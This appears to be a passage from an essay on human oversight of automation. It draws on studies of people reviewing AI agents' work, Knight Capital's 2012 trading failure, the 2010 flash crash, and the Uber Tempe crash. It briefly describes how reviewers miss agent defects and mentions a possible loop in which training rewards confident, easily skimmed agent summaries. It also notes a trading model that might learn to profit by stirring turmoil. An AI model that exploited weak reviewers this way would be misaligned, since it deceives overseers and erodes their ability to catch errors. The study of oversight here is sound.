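The most detailed measurement so far comes from a study of people checking a coding agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short programming tasks each. The agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, test it, change it or question the agent before handing it over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

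The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants experienced in delegating work to AI agents were not detectably better at checking it.

Most participants did check something. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the compulsory checks, but often they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to look over its own work. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the defect was that the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, whereas a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence capable of exposing the defect in 35 cases. In five of those they didn't see what it meant, and in four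 more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. (A reviewer who only had to refuse the code might therefore have done slightly better than 39%.)

Participants also had little idea when they had failed. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on the task was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

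The 39% could be too high or too low for everyday work. Two out of three tasks started with faulty code, which should have kept people more alert than a normally reliable agent would. There is some sign of this in the results, as participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people supplied those 11 cases, however. On the other hand, the work had no real consequences, and one participant said they would check more if the stakes were higher. The researchers also planted the defects in short programs, and a real agent's mistakes in a large codebase could be easier or harder to find.

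In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions. In one of their three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company judged finished answers using different summaries of what the agent had done. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The groups of tasks weren't equally hard, so the type of summary may not account for all of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

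The researchers then built a new display around the list of requirements and tested it on 12 other people, this time with the tasks balanced. Those who found an error found it faster. But overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% against 73% with the ordinary display, and people who accepted a wrong answer felt more sure of it than before. The researchers suspect that rows of green ticks contributed to this confidence. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

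### What developers say they do

Experiments like these give people time to check and ask them to do it. Interviews show what happens otherwise, although they can't produce a detection rate. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the authors worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Mostly they reviewed the finished code, and they had shortcuts for that:

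- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes the reviewer's check where she knows least. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". The second shortcut let through the silent defects in the experiment. But practice varied. Another developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on knowing how the code worked. Several let agents work freely only on prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm.

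Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four concentrated while planning the task, but their attention fell once the agent started producing text, and at the end they mostly checked whether the spreadsheet looked right. Afterwards, none of them could say how many functions the script contained, though a good reviewer might not count them either. A reviewer ought to know what the first function did, however, and only two could explain it. Four people are too few to generalise from.

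### Approval fatigue and the loss of skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current AI agents make people worse at overseeing them over time, which it summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer". One cause is approval fatigue. After granting an agent's repeated requests for permission, the user stops paying attention to what the requests are for. The other is a loss of skill. People who hand over their work get less of the practice they need to judge it.

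In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare emergency in which she has to step in.

This is a position paper with no new data, and its evidence is uneven. Its evidence on approval fatigue comes from a company's engineering post, a website on coding patterns with no named author, a working paper and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Its evidence on developers' shortcuts comes from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, a study Passi also co-wrote, and from Catalan and colleagues' observation of four engineers.

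The evidence on skill is stronger but less direct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed in those clinics over the same period. The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, whereas a reviewer has to notice when the AI is wrong. But a reviewer who can no longer find a growth herself will struggle to notice one that the AI has missed.

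Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply explains why reviewing an agent's work is harder, but people can learn hard jobs, and there is some evidence that they can learn this one. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They got better at choosing what to check, without checking more often.

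That improvement happened within one session, with feedback that people who approve an agent's requests at work seldom get. To show that oversight makes reviewers worse at catching problems, a study would have to follow the same reviewers for months and measure their detection rate over that time. None of the agent studies described here did this.

### What else a reviewer contributes

A reviewer may also catch mistakes that she couldn't find in the material in front of her, because she knows things that the system doesn't. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, which charges Washington state residents a different price. The agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Nothing in the request indicated otherwise, but the user knew where the family lived without looking it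 up.

But only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A reviewer's extra knowledge helps only if something prompts her to use it. The refund clerk has less to add than these users, because she usually knows the customer only through the records the software already has. She can add facts if she talks to customers or has heard, for example, that the local depot flooded on Tuesday.

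Discretion is different because the system may have applied its rules correctly. Suppose the shop accepts claims for 30 days and a customer writes on day 31 because she was in hospital. The software correctly recommends a refusal, and the clerk pays anyway. The filter formula doesn't count this in the clerk's favour, and may record it as an error. The value of such decisions is mostly a matter of argument, since it depends on what the shop thinks the rule is for. Reviewers also need to be able to act on their judgement. When the browsing agent stopped for approval, several participants wanted to propose an alternative, which a choice between "accept" and "reject" doesn't allow.

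Finally, a refusal leaves a record. If the clerk notes why she stopped each of her 120 wrong refunds, the shop may discover that a single misread courier code caused half of them. If it also caused half of all 200 mistakes, fixing it reduces the error rate from 2% to 1%, so the next 10,000 cases contain 100 mistakes, and 40 get past her. Without a clerk, the shop would depend on complaints to find these mistakes, and overpaid customers rarely complain.

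Developers already use their agents' failures to guide later work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who keeps adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revises a file of standing instructions and calls it the most important asset. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) likewise describes developers turning their supervision into reusable material.

A careless reviewer can make this record unreliable. Developers train many models on human feedback, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that if a tired user's approvals count as successes, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version would then be harder to check. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. A company that only logs approvals has a milder problem, since its records will show fewer mistakes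 than the software made.

### How much is lost when the reviewer goes

The table applies detection rates from the experiments to the 200 wrong actions in the example. It is only illustrative, because nobody measured these rates on refunds.

| Detection rate | Source | Wrong actions with review | Added by removing the reviewer | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Hardest coding task | 184 | 16 | 1.1 |
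| 20% | Least experienced radiologists, wrong suggestion | 160 | 40 | 1.3 |
| 39% | All coding tasks with silent defects | 122 | 78 | 1.6 |
| 46% | Most experienced radiologists, wrong suggestion | 108 | 92 | 1.9 |
| 75% | Easiest coding task | 50 | 150 | 4 |
| 93% | Baggage images, half with targets | 14 | 186 | 14 |

Removing a weak reviewer, one who catches 8% to 20% of mistakes, increases the number of wrong actions by about 9% to 25%. That increase would be hard to notice, and a slightly better system could make up for it. Removing a strong reviewer, one who catches at least 75% of mistakes, increases the number at least fourfold. To make up for losing a reviewer who catches 75%, the system would have to make a quarter as many mistakes as before.

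People who check a machine's plausible answers mostly fall in the upper half of the table. The exceptions were looking for defects that were easy to find or targets that appeared constantly. This suggests that removing a typical reviewer of AI output would less than double the number of mistakes that take effect. The estimate is tentative because it comes from a few small experiments and counts trivial and disastrous mistakes equally. It also leaves out the reviewer's private knowledge, discretion and notes. A clerk with a low detection rate may still be the only person who would have heard about the flood.

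A shop considering removing its clerk could estimate where she falls in the table by testing her with planted mistakes, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend for AI agents. Asking her wouldn't work, given how confident people were about the defects they missed. If she stopped 30 out of 50 planted mistakes, her true detection rate would probably lie between about 46% and 74%. The shop would have to spread the 50 over several weeks, because a sudden run of mistakes would put her on guard and make her look better than she is.

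## How errors spread at machine speed in automated trading

A person who approves actions slowly limits how many mistakes take effect, even if she catches none of them. This limit matters most when the software breaks. Suppose a broker's software proposes share orders and a trader approves 60 an hour without really checking them. If the software breaks and gets every order wrong, 60 wrong orders an hour reach the market. Without the trader, the only limit is the machine's speed. At 1,000 orders a second, the software would send 3.6 million wrong orders an hour, 60,000 times as many.

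The filter formula misses this effect because it compares a fixed number of actions with and without review. The trader's approval changes nothing over 10,000 orders, but she would need a week of round-the-clock work to approve them, while the software can send them in ten seconds. During that week, a customer or colleague would probably notice that something was wrong.

She delays correct orders just as much, so a modern broker could hardly work this way. Instead, people choose the strategy and computers place the individual orders.

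### Damage potential

A system's damage potential, the damage it can do before a person corrects it, depends according to Scharre on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs between failure and correction. Speed matters too, and so do a weapon's range and ammunition. He doesn't give a formula, but a simple version would be:

damage potential = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until the system stops

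Suppose the refund software develops a fault and pays £80 to everyone who writes in. At 50 payments a minute for half an hour, the shop loses £120,000. If a clerk approves the same payments at one a minute, the shop loses £2,400 in that time, even though she catches none of the errors. The half hour includes the time someone takes to notice the fault, work out what to do and do it.

The formula assumes that every action does the same harm and that the system can keep acting indefinitely, but a real system may run out of claims, money or ammunition.

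Scharre compares four weapons that attack radar stations, all with the same targeting fault. A homing missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance of finding a wrong target. The Harpy, which circles while it looks for radars, can search for over two and a half hours, but it destroys itself in its one attack. A hypothetical drone that carried several missiles and needed no human approval could hit one wrong target after another. If the same drone needed approval for each strike, its controller could call off the remaining strikes after the first mistake.

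Something similar happened with the American Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, the operator accepted the identification, and the jet's crew died. The operator had not caught the error, but the army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Even so, nine days later an operator made a battery ready when it was set to fire by itself, and it shot down an American fighter. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft, which seems plausible, though nobody can test it.

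A fault does more damage when several systems share it. Scharre points out that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. The contrast is weaker when people follow a common instruction. A hundred clerks with the same wrong rule in their handbook will all get the same cases wrong, though more slowly than software would.

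### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

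The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A customer who wanted 1,000 shares might get them through ten orders of 100, so the router had to count the shares bought and stop at 1,000. One of its old features, Power Peg, included a counter to do this. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

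This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg. Then Knight wrote new code, intended to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

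The first warnings came on the morning of 1 August. From about 8:01, orders for pre-market trading triggered 97 automated internal emails to staff that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

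Senior staff saw that something was wrong because a large position was building up in the 33 Account. But they couldn't quickly tell where it came from, since the account temporarily held positions from several sources, including trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Their monitoring program sent no alerts, didn't display the limits for each account, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

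Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a natural guess, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day. But without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight now had the fault.

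Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. A person approving one trade a minute without stopping would have needed more than seven years. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost over $460 million.

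That is an average of about $10 million a minute, or $115 a trade at roughly 89,000 trades a minute. Stopping the router ten minutes earlier would not necessarily have saved $100 million, because the loss includes the cost of unwinding the positions, which depended on the prices Knight could get afterwards. The pace may also have changed when the failed repair brought in seven more servers. Knight's own trades moved prices too, so later trades could cost more than earlier ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half the trades.

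The $460 million also measures only Knight's loss. Some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have, and some got worse ones. Part of Knight's loss was therefore other investors' gain, and the total harm to the market could be more or less than $460 million.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's router was faulty, but a market can also fall sharply when each program follows its instructions. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down over 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

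They traced the crash to a large sale of E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. Investors were nervous about Europe's debts, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 pm a fund company, identified by the press as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. The program's target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

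This rule made the program sell faster when the market was busier. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell 4,500 in the next, and if trading doubled, so would that target. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) points out that the program's own selling increased the trading volume, which made it sell faster still.

High volume usually suggests plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of it came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. They bought contracts from the fund and passed them back and forth among themselves. According to the official findings, they traded over 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program counted all of these trades, although they brought in almost no new buyers.

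By 2:45:28 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' waiting orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, reported that the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts. E-mini prices move in steps of a quarter of a point, and about 500 contracts were usually on offer at the best price. Selling 1,100 might ordinarily have moved the price two or three steps, but these sales moved it 51. The formula for damage potential doesn't work here, because the effect of each sale depended on what everyone else's computers had just done.

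The fall triggered an automatic safeguard at the exchange, which stopped E-mini trades for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was almost back to where it had been before the drop. The selling program kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price was rising while the program was still selling, so its selling alone was not enough to keep the price falling.

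Shares had no such safeguard. CME Group told Congress that the share market kept falling steeply after E-minis stopped falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, many of them based on orders from small investors. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, but someone who had sold at half price didn't qualify.

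### What high-frequency traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined whether high-frequency traders changed how they traded during the crash. They had a record of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, including the account on each side. They picked out 16 accounts, from over 15,000, that had traded extremely often on the earlier days without building up large holdings. They then measured how these accounts' holdings changed with the price, second by second.

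High-frequency traders kept trading during the fall, and their strategy barely changed. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, but in the minutes of the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. High-frequency traders could not have absorbed that difference without holding far more than they normally did.

But their normal behaviour may have made the fall worse. Over the three earlier days, they made 34% of the sales in which the seller took an existing bid instead of waiting for a buyer. In the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step, their share was 55%. They tended to take the last bids at the old price before slower traders could. On 6 May, shortly before the pause, they also quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price fell much further.

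In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the published version, they are more cautious and say that their analysis of holdings and prices can't show which caused which. Their data also covered only completed trades. If a firm withdrew its bids as the price fell, the withdrawal would have made the crash worse but would not appear in the data.

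Others questioned the fund's role. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, Waddell & Reed replied that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. That is a fair comparison for the whole day, but the fund sold them all in about 20 minutes. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, several market participants also said the sale wasn't the cause. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

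In April 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with using automated orders to manipulate the market. Scharre recounts that the CFTC's head of enforcement called him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. The following year, the trader pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. His plea doesn't establish how much of the crash he caused. If his orders did contribute, some of the programs that day were reacting to supply and demand that didn't exist.

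### Why small faults escalated

The sociologist Charles Perrow called a system "tightly coupled" when trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next, with little slack between them. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to improvise. Perrow argued that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex will inevitably have some accidents, which he called "normal accidents", because nobody can foresee every way in which the parts will interact.

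Knight's router was tightly coupled to the exchanges. Orders went out as soon as the router produced them, and nothing in between could hold back a suspicious one. A queue that delayed orders by even a minute would have given other software time to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

Complexity made the fault hard to understand. A change to a counter in 2005 and the reuse of a flag in 2012 were each harmless alone, but together they caused the fault when one server was missed. Staff then made it worse by removing the new code, which was sensible given what they knew. Operators of complex plants have similarly made accidents worse by responding to misleading instruments.

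The SEC found, however, that a simple second check of the installation could have averted Knight's failure, so it was not inevitable. Perrow's theory explains well why the mistake grew so fast, but not why Knight let it happen.

In the flash crash, the coupling was between firms and between markets. Traders who bought cheap E-minis sold the matching shares at the same time, so the fall spread from futures to shares within minutes. The five-second pause briefly restored some slack. Futures and shares moved differently afterwards, which suggests that the pause helped. However, this is only one event, and CME Group, which drew the comparison, was praising its own safeguard. Buyers might have returned anyway once E-minis were cheap enough.

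### Warnings about AI-driven trading

Central banks now worry about trading systems that learn their own strategies. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could end up with similar investments and react to a shock in the same way, making the shock worse. This resembles the problem of copies with a shared fault, but here the models belong to different firms and can cause harm even if none of them is faulty. The committee also considered that a model might learn that it makes more money when markets are in turmoil, and then act in ways that make turmoil more likely, without anyone having intended this.

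The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. The Board was warning about what might happen, not reporting a crash that AI had caused.

It is also unclear how much AI acts directly in finance. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms said only 2% of their AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. But the survey covered all kinds of work, not just trading, and a single autonomous system can place many orders.

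Having people approve the models' trades again would solve only part of the problem. If fifty traders approve the same model's advice to sell, they all still sell, much as landlords who accept similar recommendations can raise rents together. The traders would take longer than fifty computers, though, so other investors would have more time to buy.

### Missing people or missing limits

The Knight case allows a rough comparison of what different checks would have done. The last row assumes Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady pace.

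| Check | Result on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| A person approves each customer's order | No change, because the 212 orders were genuine |
| A person approves each order leaving the router, at one a minute | At most 45 orders in 45 minutes, and almost no legitimate business |
| People watch the positions but nothing stops the router automatically | Over 4 million trades, as happened |
| The router stops when the 33 Account reaches its limit | About a second of trading |

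The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop the router. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost roughly 7% of that amount. A 7% loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

Either a slow human approver or an automatic limit would have prevented nearly all of the $460 million loss, so there is no sensible way to divide it between the lack of an approver and the lack of a limit. But Knight could easily have connected the limit, whereas it could not have had someone approve every order on a router that handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. It already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

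Knight also had controls that checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault arose after that point, so a human approver in the same place would have missed it too. People can also place large orders by mistake. In 2022 a Citigroup trader entered a wrong figure and sold about $1.4 billion of shares.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders. After the 2012 failure, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of market access.

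The human intermediary still matters. Knight needed an automatic limit because no one was approving the router's orders. A person who approves actions one at a time also limits their volume, so a firm that removes that person increases the potential damage unless it sets another limit.

The flash crash offers a comparison that is closer to an experiment. The CFTC and SEC staff found that the same fund had carried out a similarly large sale within the previous year, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May 2010, the same number took about 20 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the fund had both left out the manual trading and dropped the instructions about price and time, and because the market was unusually fragile that day.

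A minimum price would have halted the sale even if nobody was watching. A person watching could also have halted it, since 13 minutes passed between the start of the program and the pause. But the last 12.75 points of the price drop took half a second, too fast for a person to react.

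## The time left to notice a failure and stop it

Knight Capital's staff had about 45 minutes to stop the router and spent some of that time on a repair that made the fault worse. Whether a person on the loop can limit the damage depends on how two lengths of time compare. The first is the intervention window, which runs from the start of a failure to the last moment at which stopping it still prevents most of the harm. The second is the delay before the system actually stops. This delay has five parts:

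1. Noticing that something is wrong
2. Understanding it well enough to choose a response
3. Getting the authority to act
4. Reaching the control
5. Waiting for the system to obey

The person can protect someone only if the whole delay is shorter than the window. Suppose the refund software develops a fault at 2:00 pm and starts paying 6,000 claims of £80 that it should refuse. The table uses invented times to show the same clerk at two payment speeds.

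| Time | What the clerk does | Paid so far, at 50 a minute | Paid so far, at 500 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Nothing, as the fault has just started | 0 | 0 |
| 2:10 | Notices an unusual number of payments | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2:25 | Works out that the software is paying everyone | 1,250 | 6,000 |
| 2:40 | Gets her manager's permission to stop it | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 2:42 | Logs in and presses stop | 2,100 | 6,000 |
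| 2:45 | Sees the last queued payments go out | 2,250 | 6,000 |

If "most of the harm" means more than half, the window closes at the 3,000th payment. At the slower speed that takes an hour, so the clerk, who takes 45 minutes, stops the payments in time and saves the shop £300,000 of the £480,000 at risk. At the faster speed the window closes after six minutes, before she notices anything, even though she is on the loop and has the same stop button in both cases.

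She could also skip some of the parts. If the shop lets her stop payments on suspicion, she can press the button at 2:12, and at the slower speed only 750 wrong refunds go out. This is a good policy for refunds because a false alarm only keeps some customers waiting, but it doesn't work everywhere. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) distinguishes processes that an operator can simply shut down from those that must be stabilised, such as an aircraft in the air, which a pilot can't stop while working out what is wrong.

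### Watching a system that rarely fails

Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed to handle abnormal conditions. She saw several ironies in this arrangement. The designer automates people's work because he or she considers them unreliable, then relies on a person to notice when the automation fails. The computer has the job because it does it better than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether the computer is doing it properly.

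Bainbridge writes, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

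Automation can also hide a fault. If a tank springs a leak, a controller may open the inlet valve wider to keep the level steady. The gauge reads normal until the valve is fully open, and then the level drops. By the time the operator sees a sign of trouble, much of the time to respond has passed. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual movements, such as the valve's.

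### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

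| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and the software predicts no collision | Still looking down |
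| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | The automated system disengages | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

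The software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to make the impact less severe.

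The car had a second braking system, made by Volvo, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated this system with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and a driver might brake less sharply, but it suggests that braking as late as about 1.4 seconds before impact could still have prevented the crash. The operator had a clear view of the pedestrian from at least 5.6 seconds before impact, so she had a little over four seconds to start braking.

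She looked down just before the window opened and looked up just after it closed. She then needed only about a second to understand the situation and turn the wheel. Nearly all of the delay came before she noticed, and keeping her hands near the wheel could shorten only the time after that.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The half-hour limit on vigilance doesn't explain this, since she had put the phone there before setting off. But the NTSB also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The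 company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it seldom checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator.

Uber's design relied on the operator to do what the emergency braking would otherwise have done. Uber had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't resolve conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems, removed the one-second pause and put a second person back in the car.

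### How fast drivers take over

The Tempe operator was distracted, so her delay is weak evidence of how quickly drivers in general respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined average takeover times from 129 studies of cars with at least partial automation, comparing conditions within each study as well as results across studies. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something else that required looking away. Age had no consistent effect.

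*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the literature. Averages in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times in real cars may differ from those in the simulators that researchers often use. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

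A car that gave drivers only the average takeover time would give many of them too little. Suppose nine drivers take two seconds each and a tenth takes nine. Their average is 2.7 seconds, but even a four-second window is too short for the tenth. Real takeover times are skewed in the same way, according to Liang and colleagues, with some drivers needing far longer than average. Martens and Zhang (2020), who co-wrote the 129-study analysis, point out in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are the outliers in such data. Safety therefore depends on the slowest drivers, whose times the average represents least well.

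These studies usually time drivers from the moment the car alerts them to take over. That leaves out the time a system takes to detect its own failure, which was the main problem in Tempe. About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator had taken the wheel three seconds after an alert. If a similar alert had sounded when the radar first detected the pedestrian, and she had responded as quickly, she would have had control 2.6 seconds before impact. But the software had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle in another lane, so no alert sounded. Alerts help with failures that the system can detect, and a person watching is supposed to catch the others.

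A driver who takes the wheel may still crash. Martens and Zhang note that their analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards. Earlier warnings generally help, but Liang and colleagues found that results get worse again when the warning comes much too early, perhaps partly because drivers mistake it for a false alarm.

Scharre draws a similar distinction for self-driving cars. A steering wheel and brake let an attentive person act as a real safeguard when the car is moving slowly. When the car is at highway speed in dense traffic and the person is inattentive, he calls the wheel and brake "merely the illusion of control".

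### Noticing the failure without understanding it

People who have been watching a machine do a task tend to be slow and clumsy when they have to take it over. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and attribute it partly to lost skill and partly to lost situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this by having people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The amount of awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the program was working. This fits the idea, explored further in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), that sharing a task between person and machine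 may keep the person better prepared than handing over all of it.

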